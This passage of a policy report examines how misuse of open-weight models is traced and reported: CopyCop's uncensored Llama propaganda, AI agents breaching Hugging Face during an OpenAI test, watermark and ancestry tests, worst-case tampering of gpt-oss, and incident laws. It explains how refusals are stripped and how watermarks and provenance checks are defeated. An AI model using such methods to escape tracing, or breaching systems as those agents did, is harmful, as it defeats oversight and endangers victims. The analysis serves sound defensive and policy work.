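Together, these findings make a strong case that Dougan used a model on his own servers, which Recorded Future rates as very likely. The evidence for a specific model is much weaker. The company picked two uncensored 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama because they were the most popular that roughly fitted Dougan's description and the cutoff date. It calls them likely candidates in some places, but in another it says only that CopyCop is potentially using one of them.

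There are good reasons to be cautious about that choice. The base model's cutoff was March 2023, not January, though models often misstate their cutoff. The company also describes the two candidates as versions of Llama 3.1, while their names refer to Llama 3. And researchers had found thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face by then, so a less popular one could have produced the same text.

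Much of the evidence exists only because Dougan talked publicly about his work and his network published articles without checking them. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain some of the messages left in the articles. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes. If a more discreet operator used one, investigators might have only the finished articles. They may be able to infer from the text that a model wrote it, but they usually can't identify the model.

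Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama on Dougan's servers, but web hosts could take down CopyCop's sites and social networks could limit the spread of their articles. CopyCop had prepared for takedowns by placing copies of some French sites at other addresses.

### Terrorist plots

Public evidence on terrorists' use of AI comes mainly from arrests and attacks. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases in which someone used AI to help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause these deaths, since some attackers might have succeeded without it.

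The totals also don't show how investigators identified each tool, how sure they were, or how many of the tools ran on open weights. A prosecutor may have strong evidence in a suspect's saved chatbot conversations, but if the suspect used a private model and deleted everything, the police might never learn that a model was involved. Charges can also come months or years after the conduct, so today's cases partly reflect older models.

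Tech Against Terrorism's head argues that an uncensored open-weight model on private hardware would suit terrorists very well because it is cheap and adaptable, and no company can see the requests or withdraw access. Other terrorism researchers are less worried about AI, arguing that terrorists tend to choose simple, familiar tools and that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without changing what they can do. A counterargument is that downloaded models are becoming simple and familiar too.

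This argument explains why terrorists might want private models, but it isn't evidence that many use them. Using a popular chatbot is still easier than downloading and setting up a model, and people who act alone on impulse may not think much about logs. Careful groups have more reason to make the effort, and they are also the least likely to appear in a list of arrests.

In a test of 27 models, Tech Against Terrorism found that two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. This shows how such models would respond to terrorists, which matters for prevention, but the test didn't measure how often terrorists make such requests.

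If terrorists use a private model, no AI company can alert the police, so somebody else has to notice the plot, such as a relative, an informant or a shopkeeper who sells them suspicious materials.

### A complete attack log without a model

A victim can have detailed records of an attack and still not know which model was behind it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company recovered a log of more than 17,000 events. It could reconstruct the order of the attack and identify which passwords and keys the agents had reached. The agents seemed to be using a framework designed for security research. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one.

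Five days later, according to Elastic, OpenAI stated that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack during an internal test. OpenAI could identify them because it had run them. If a criminal had used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on private machines, Z.AI would have had nothing to check, and the model might still be unknown.

A victim's log records what an attacker did, but different models can enter the same commands, so the log may not show which model was used. Whoever ran the model has that information, along with the requests sent to it and the account used.

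| Case | Where the model ran | What identified it | Confidence in the model's identity | Who could stop that use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's service | The malware called Gemini by name | Very high | Google |
| LAMEHUG | A service reached through Hugging Face | The malware called Qwen by name | Very high | Hugging Face |
| CopyCop | Private servers | Leftover text, a filmed script and Dougan's remarks | High for a private Llama model, low for the exact version | Whoever controlled or could seize the servers |
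| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's test | OpenAI's own statement | Very high, but only after OpenAI spoke | OpenAI |

Although Qwen and Llama are both open-weight models, LAMEHUG's requests to Qwen went through a company that could keep records and cut off access. CopyCop's operator ran Llama on his own servers and held the corresponding records himself, so investigators had to rely on what he published, said and accidentally revealed.

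### How often do incident databases name the model?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often entries in incident databases include the name of the model involved. Such a figure would be useful, but researchers would first need to decide what counts as naming a model, because "ChatGPT" is a service that has used many models and "Llama" covers a family of models and thousands of modified copies. Most entries in a database could include the name of a tool even if very few specify the exact model.

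The reports on LAMEHUG show how a model's name can get lost even when investigators know it. CERT-UA named Qwen in its full alert, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a copy. However, the database's headline for the incident mentions only a "Large Language Model". SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary from the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to, also leaves out the name. Axios refers to an open-source model hosted on Hugging Face. Someone who compiled a database from summaries and news stories could easily record the model as unknown.

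Statements of confidence can disappear in the same way. CERT-UA had moderate confidence that APT28 was responsible. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, simply attributes the malware to APT28. Later evidence may have justified this, but a reader of the entry's description wouldn't know that CERT-UA was initially less certain.

An entry can also name a model that investigators have not tied to a specific harm. The OECD's incident monitor includes *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), based on the study by SentinelOne and Censys. Its AI-generated summary states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open-source models, including Llama and Gemma, for scams, phishing and other crimes. The scan found these models on exposed servers and showed that criminals could use them. Because an installed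 model is not evidence of a crime, this entry should not be counted as a case of Llama misuse.

Databases would be more useful for comparing closed and open-weight models if they recorded who ran the model, what evidence identified it and how confident the investigators were. Even then, closed and hosted models would tend to be overrepresented among entries that name the model.

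## Laboratory tests: tracing models and estimating misuse before release

The investigators who exposed CopyCop had many of its articles but could not establish which version of Llama had written them. Some researchers are trying to trace a text or model file to the model it came from. Others test models before release to find out what the most dangerous user could get them to do, because nobody can monitor a downloaded model.

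### Watermarks added during generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark can be hidden in this choice. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how Google's SynthID-Text does this. The software draws several candidate tokens, scores each with a secret key, and picks one through a tournament that favours high scores. The text reads normally but contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce. A detector with the same key recomputes the scores and checks their average.

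Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose, to simplify, that the key favours half of all tokens and that the watermark raises their share in a text from 50% to 60%. About 3% of unmarked 100-token texts would reach a share of 60% or more by chance. At 400 tokens, fewer than one unmarked text in 20,000 would. A stronger watermark needs less text, and *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reported detection from as few as 25 tokens.

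SynthID-Text did less well when Nemecek and colleagues tested it on two open-weight models. With the detector set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, it caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. It did little better than guessing on computer code, where there is often only one sensible next token. *TextSeal* (2026) adds that SynthID-Text's original detector does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate and works much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

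Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic watermarks every Claude model released after August 2, 2026. At the rates above, a detector would miss most fake bank messages of about 150 words. If it caught one, the watermark would identify the company, which could then search its logs. Anthropic says the mark doesn't identify a user, but outsiders can't confirm this because a company could secretly give each customer a different key. A complete rewrite removes the mark, while a letter that a person wrote and Claude polished may carry it, since the mark shows only that a model was involved.

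This kind of watermark does not work for downloaded models, because users can replace the software that picks the tokens on their own computers. The lack of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. If detectors for Claude and Gemini become widely available, investigators will trace more harmful text to closed models, and an even larger share of published cases will involve them.

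### Watermarks built into the weights

The developer of an open-weight model has to put the watermark into the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked text. One way is to train a copy of the model to imitate the output of a watermarked original. Another is to add a secret pattern of small random changes to some of the weights. The detector then needs the text and the secret pattern, and in some methods the model as well.

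In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such watermarks survive the changes people commonly make to downloaded models. They put several watermarks into a version of Llama 2, modified it and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. They set their detector to flag 5% of unmarked texts. For one watermark of the imitation type, it recognised 99% of the texts from the unmodified model and almost as many after compression. But merging the model with an unmarked one, or training it further, could largely erase the watermark. In one case, further training on general text cut detection to 22%, while narrower training on mathematics did less damage. None of the watermarks survived every common change.

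Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that compression, too, can make watermarks undetectable, but nearly all the watermarks survived compression in the tests. This matters because about three quarters of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues counted were compressed copies. A watermark might well survive compression if it had already survived the changes used to make the uncensored original. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test the deletion of a single internal direction, a common way to remove refusals. This method changes a model less than long retraining does, so it may leave more of the watermark intact.

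Newer watermarks are more durable. More than 40,000 merged models are public on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated merges while training the watermark into the model. This raised detection after one type of merge by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Ordinary further training still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 40%, depending on the subject of the text. In *OpenStamp* (2026), a new watermark withstood further training better than three older ones, but all four weakened.

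Even a watermark that nothing could remove would identify the model, not the user, because every downloaded copy carries the same mark. Developers also cannot add a watermark to copies that people already have, so someone worried about watermarks can use an older model.

### Tests of ancestry

Other methods look for traces that training itself leaves, so they also work on models whose developers took no precautions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether they were trained independently. A model has thousands of interchangeable units, and its random starting weights influence which unit does which job. Further training adjusts the units but mostly leaves them in place. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions.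 If the two models started from separate random weights, the positions agree only by chance, and the researchers can calculate exactly how often chance would produce a given level of agreement.

They tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was first trained on. They also used the test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

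The test fails if someone rearranges the model's units, which can be done without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that lines the units up first. It works despite rearrangement and on models of different designs, but its error rate is no longer exact. Neither version detects distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers without copying any of its weights.

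Investigators often can't get a model's weights, for example when a criminal chatbot runs on its seller's server. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, and compares the first token of each reply. If the suspect's tokens match the supposed parent's significantly more often than they match those of any unrelated model, the test flags the two as related. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the flagged pairs were related, and the test found 80% to 90% of the related pairs.

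Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody had altered a model to fool the test. *Stemma* (2026), which describes a similar test, makes the same assumption. It may not hold if a seller wants to hide a chatbot's origin. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a harder task, in which a method had to place 163 models in the right family from their answers alone. It succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for chance, which is accurate enough to justify investigating further but not to support an accusation.

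#### When there is only a text

Tracing is hardest when nobody has access to the model, which is the most common situation in investigations of fraud and propaganda. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, and models retain slightly more of what they were trained on late than early. Modified copies inherit this pattern, so a developer that recorded the order can check whether a suspect model predicts the later examples better. In all but six of more than 40 modified models, a match as strong as the one found would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

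A developer can also test whether text came from its model when it can't query the model that produced the text. It repeats the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the reruns. In tests, this worked with as little as a few hundred tokens. Another method, which looks for phrases shared with the training data, needs less computation but required several hundred thousand tokens.

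A single fake bank message is probably too short for either method, but CopyCop's hundreds of websites might contain enough text for both. Meta would have to cooperate, since the tests need Llama's training data in the original order. A positive result would show that the articles came from a model derived from Llama, but would not by itself show which uncensored version, because the versions share the same original training.

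| Method | What the tester needs | False alarms | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during generation | A text and the secret key | 1% in the test above | Different software, or a rewrite of the text |
| Watermark in the weights | A text and the secret pattern; sometimes the model | 5% in the test above | Merging or further training |
| Comparison of weights | Both model files | Exact rate, which the tester sets; approximate in the second version | Distillation; for the first version, rearranged units |
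| Comparison of answers | Access to both models and some unrelated ones | 5% to 10% of the pairs flagged | Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise |
| Order of training data | The ordered data, plus a model to question or a text | Exact rate for a model; approximate for a text when the developer uses reruns | Too little text, or no record of the order |

### Why nobody compares every pair

Ancestry tests compare two models at a time, so they work best when someone already has a suspect model and a likely parent. Mapping a whole repository takes far more comparisons, because *n* models form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. There are 210 pairs among 21 models and about 500 billion among one million.

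At one comparison a second, 500 billion comparisons would take one computer almost 16,000 years, or 10,000 computers about 19 months. Each new upload would add another million pairs to compare. A test that wrongly flagged only one in a million unrelated pairs would also produce about 500,000 false matches.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares each model with 37 well-known base models instead of with every other model, so a million models require 37 million comparisons. The program reads only a sample of each file, typically 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. Such a tool would be useful because more than 60% of models on Hugging Face declare no parent.

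In their main test, the program identified the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but a program that raises false alarms on nearly 3% of unrelated pairs would still raise none in 107 about one time in 20. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 37,000 false matches in 37 million comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative, so the program gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. It also can't identify a parent that isn't among the 37.

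A complete family tree of the models on Hugging Face would still leave out private files. If police seized a fraudster's computer, the tree could help them identify what the model on it descended from, but it wouldn't lead them to the computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing methods to fingerprints, which are useful even though criminals can avoid leaving them. It argues that the main obstacle to wider use is getting the platforms that distribute models to adopt these methods.

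### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Tracing begins after someone has noticed a harm, but a developer about to give up control of a model may prefer to know in advance how bad the harm could be. Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the model refuses harmful requests, which is little help in judging what it can do once someone has removed the refusals.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, first to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

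They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protection. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was a point ahead. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore holds for OpenAI's own tests taken together, but not for every test.

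In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and gpt-oss again stayed below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, but only slightly, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

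OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, but at least one choice in the study worked against the company. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it probably was. They also acknowledged that they might have missed some of its capabilities because their training data was limited and their supporting software was simple. The result is therefore an upper limit only for attackers who are no better at this kind of work than OpenAI's team was in 2025, a group that probably includes most criminals but perhaps not every government.

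### Choosing the attacker in advance

A worst-case test depends on who the developer assumes the worst user to be. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without this description, a developer could see worrying results and then decide that only an implausibly skilled attacker could achieve them. Two companies could also report that their models are safe but mean different things by "safe".

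Wallace and colleagues were clear about their attacker's skills and money, but less clear about how long the attacker would keep trying or what kind of organisation would be behind the attempt. They also simulated a team of experts, although the High threshold in biology is about helping novices. This apparent mismatch makes sense if an expert might retrain the model and upload it for novices to use, as the makers of uncensored models already do.

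Misjudging how a model will be misused is a more serious problem when its weights are open, because the developer may never discover the mistake. OpenAI learned from its logs that it had guessed wrong about GPT-3, but a developer that tests for the wrong attacker and then publishes the weights has no logs of how people use the copies they run themselves.

### What a worst-case test can replace

The developer of a closed model may first learn that it helps with something dangerous when a customer tries it. A worst-case test can reveal this earlier and without harming anyone. If the test is thorough and the model can't do the task, the developer also has less need to watch for people attempting it. Testing can therefore replace some monitoring, and it may be the more important of the two for rare, catastrophic harms, where even the first case should be prevented.

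But the test measures only what a model could do and, unlike logs, doesn't record what people actually do with it. Even the unmodified gpt-oss could presumably write a convincing fake bank message, but OpenAI's study doesn't show how many people use it for that, who they are, or whether their number is growing. A developer also couldn't use the test to recognise a victim, close an account or warn another company. In the formula for published cases, the test may limit the severity of the worst acts, but it doesn't provide the number of acts or any of the shares that come to light.

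The result can also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that so many attempts might deter someone attacking a live system, but that a well-funded group could afford them when searching published code for flaws. More groups can afford them as computing gets cheaper, and better supporting software can improve the performance of the same weights. A developer can repeat its tests every few months. If a later test shows more risk, the developer can warn people and stop offering the download, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

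Like the critics of marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues also warn that many small steps can add up to a dangerous level.

### What developers reported in 2025

Few developers published anything similar. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten model families, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Of the ten, only gpt-oss came with tampering tests, and no developer mentioned staged deployment, tracing methods or training a model to resist tampering.

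The companies may not have used these methods, may have used them without writing about it, or may have found that no good method existed. The last explanation is quite plausible for watermarks in weights, because further training easily erases them. It is less plausible for staged deployment, which OpenAI had used in 2019. The survey also stops in October 2025, so it does not cover Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5 was one of the ten families surveyed.

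The most commonly reported safeguard was selecting training data for safety, which six of the ten mentioned. If a model never learns something dangerous, developers don't have to detect users asking for it. The evidence that this works is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that removing harmful data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. However, OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for skills with both good and bad uses, such as finding flaws in software. The same problem applies to fraud, because writing a fake letter from a bank takes the same skills as writing a real one.

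## What laws and company documents assume about reporting

In 2025 developers could mostly decide what to disclose about their models. Most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of very large models to report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to be able to see how people use its model, but in practice the duty to report begins only when the developer learns of an incident.

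### The three laws

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that harm from them could spread widely across the EU. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of an openly licensed model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests, maintain cybersecurity, and track and report serious incidents.

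Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, the deadline for a first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is sensible, but it leaves developers with a duty to report incidents and few ways of finding them. The Code does suggest checking outside sources such as police and media reports, which is roughly how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2.

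Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act is very similar because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has yet had to report anything under it.

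| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to property | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
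| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | The same developers as in California | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

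*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights New York's shorter reporting deadline as a difference from California. The New York State Senate (2026) published the bill with the amendments in January. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so they never start for an incident the developer doesn't learn about.

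### What changes when the weights are public

Both states treat publishing a model's weights as deployment. New York's definition covers making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer must therefore publish a transparency report before or alongside the weights, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties work as well for open weights as for an API, because the developer has all the relevant facts before release.

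The duty to report incidents fits open weights less well. California's statute, in the copy on the legal website Counsel Stack, defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York uses the same four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
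- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Theft of the weights hardly matters once the developer has released them to everyone. Deception of the developer requires controls or monitoring to get around, and the developer has none on a stranger's computer. A catastrophe or a loss of control could still happen with a downloaded copy, but the developer would have to hear about it from someone else.

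Under New York's text, a single incident counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The theft of $6.34 billion from Binance would meet the financial threshold, but it would count only if a covered model had committed it largely by itself. Nobody has publicly tied the theft to any model.

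The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have excluded even more cases. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer of open weights could often have argued that the person who modified the model was the real cause. The amended text requires only that the model materially contributed to the harm.

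Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Governor Hochul's memorandum on her agreement with the legislature. According to the memorandum, if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, a developer's report on an incident "may describe limitations" on what the developer knows about it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as a way for companies to limit their liability by separating what they controlled from what others did. This allowance would make an incomplete report easier to file, but it wouldn't help a developer discover an incident.

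According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of California's bill would have required developers to disclose whether they had the ability to shut down a model "under their control" in a critical incident, but would not have required them to keep that ability. The disclosure would not have covered copies on other people's computers, which the developer does not control.

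#### Which open-weight models are large enough?

Many open-weight models fall below these thresholds. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 and is below all three. Both models date from 2024, and some newer ones are probably larger. But a model can become more dangerous without much more computing, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.AI gave an existing base model further training in security tasks.

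California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Federal plans

A bill in the US Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would create national rules. Its July text lists much the same incidents as the state laws but drops some of their conditions. For instance, unauthorised access to the weights would count even if nobody got hurt. This would give closed developers more to report, but would make little difference to a developer that publishes its weights.

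Large developers would also have to undergo an annual independent audit and register with the federal government, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill would displace the rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, and New York's law has a similar provision. Public reporting matters for open-weight models because an outsider is more likely than the developer to notice a problem. However, New York's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

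The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT works as described, but would find no records at OpenAI of what people do with gpt-oss on their own computers. The six companies don't include Z.AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which publish some of the most widely used open weights.

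### One fraud under these rules

Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result to a repository. An unknown person in another country downloads this copy, runs it on a private computer, and uses it to write fake bank messages to people in Paris, Los Angeles and New York. Four hundred of them lose $3,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. To make the laws as likely as possible to apply, suppose also that the original model exceeds every computing threshold, its developer is a large company, and New York's law is already in force.

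California and New York would not require a report of this fraud. The loss would have to be more than 800 times as large to reach $1 billion, and a person directed the fraud, so the model did not act without human oversight. The same would be true if the fraudster had used the developer's API, even though the company could then have found the messages in its logs and closed the account. The thresholds in these laws therefore exclude ordinary fraud whether or not the developer can see it.

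The EU's law might apply, because serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, but it is unclear whether losses of $1.2 million spread over 400 people would be serious enough. If they were, a developer that follows the Code would have 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of its model's involvement. The developer might read about the fraud in a newspaper, but the article would probably describe the messages and the losses without naming a model.

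The hobbyist would probably have no duty to report under the EU's rules. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. New York's law doesn't cover the repository either, because companies that only host, use or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

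| Who | What they would probably know | Duty to report under the three laws |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | The model, the requests and the victims | None |
| The hobbyist | How the copy differs from the original | Probably none |
| The repository | Who uploaded the copy, how often people downloaded it, and perhaps some network addresses | None |
| The original developer | That modified copies exist | Possibly in the EU, if it learned of its model's involvement |
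| The victims' banks | The messages, the payments and the accounts that received them | None, though banking rules may require a report |
| The police | What victims and banks tell them, and the model if they seize the computer | None |

The developer is the only party that might have a duty to report, but it knows almost nothing about the fraud. The banks know the most about the harm, but they have no particular reason to ask which model wrote the messages. Even if a bank suspected a language model, it probably couldn't identify which one from a short message.

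New York's office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2028. If the office doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, readers won't be able to tell whether a low total means there were few incidents or many that no developer could see. A developer of open weights could also file no reports for years and truthfully say that it knew of no incidents.

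### What Concordia AI and Z.AI propose

Tse and colleagues address this problem more directly than the laws do. Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green-zone models with ordinary precautions. Yellow-zone models need additional measures, such as a staged release or access only for approved users. Developers should suspend the release of red-zone models. If a developer learns that a model is in the red zone only after publishing it, other organisations have to deal with the consequences.

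The more general framework that Tse and colleagues build on has three main tools for the yellow zone: identity checks on users, filters on the API's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three require the developer to control access to the model. They therefore want developers of open weights to be more cautious before release, since an ability that would be acceptable behind an API may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

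Part of their reasoning is that publication gives every kind of user access at the same time, so skilled users can remove the safeguards for everyone else. In the fraud case, the hobbyist did the technical work and the fraudster only had to find the file.

Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect ways to learn about misuse after a model is released. They acknowledge that these methods would still leave a gap in knowledge, and the fraud case illustrates why.

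- *Abuse of comparable APIs.* These cases could alert the open-weight developer to fake bank messages as a type of misuse, but not to these 400 victims.
- *Public derivatives.* The developer could find the hobbyist's copy on the repository, test it and count its downloads. It would not know which of the people who downloaded the copy was the fraudster.
- *Shared warnings.* A bank or another AI company could alert the developer. This is the only one of the three that could reveal the particular fraud, but somebody would first have to work out which model was involved.

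These signals are more useful for deciding what to do next than for finding individual crimes. If many people download a copy advertised for fraud, for example, the developer might strengthen its next model's safeguards or warn banks. The signals can also be easy to collect, since anyone can search a repository.

Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules that allow such releases. Its admission that developers lose track of their models is more credible because it gives critics an argument against Z.AI's own business. The framework describes distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main places where someone can still check users' identities and monitor use. But Z.AI also benefits if others take over some of this work. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

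They also see limits to what platforms can do. People who upload a modified model don't reliably carry over the original's restrictions on use, so a repository that enforces the terms on each model's page may be enforcing weaker terms than the original developer chose.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on what they tell the public about their models. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies in the 2024 edition earned an average of 15% of the available points for information about their models' downstream impact, the lowest average of any area.

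*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, dates from December 2025 and covers 13 companies. It reports average scores of 29% for impact and 25% for usage data. The average overall score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100. The researchers replaced 55 of the index's 100 questions and kept only nine unchanged. Only one question in the impact category came from the earlier editions, so the higher impact score doesn't mean that companies became more open about impact.

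The new edition also has a category for monitoring after release, which includes whether a company discloses incidents of misuse.

| Company | Flagship model | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Meta | Open-weight | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0% | 0% | 0% |
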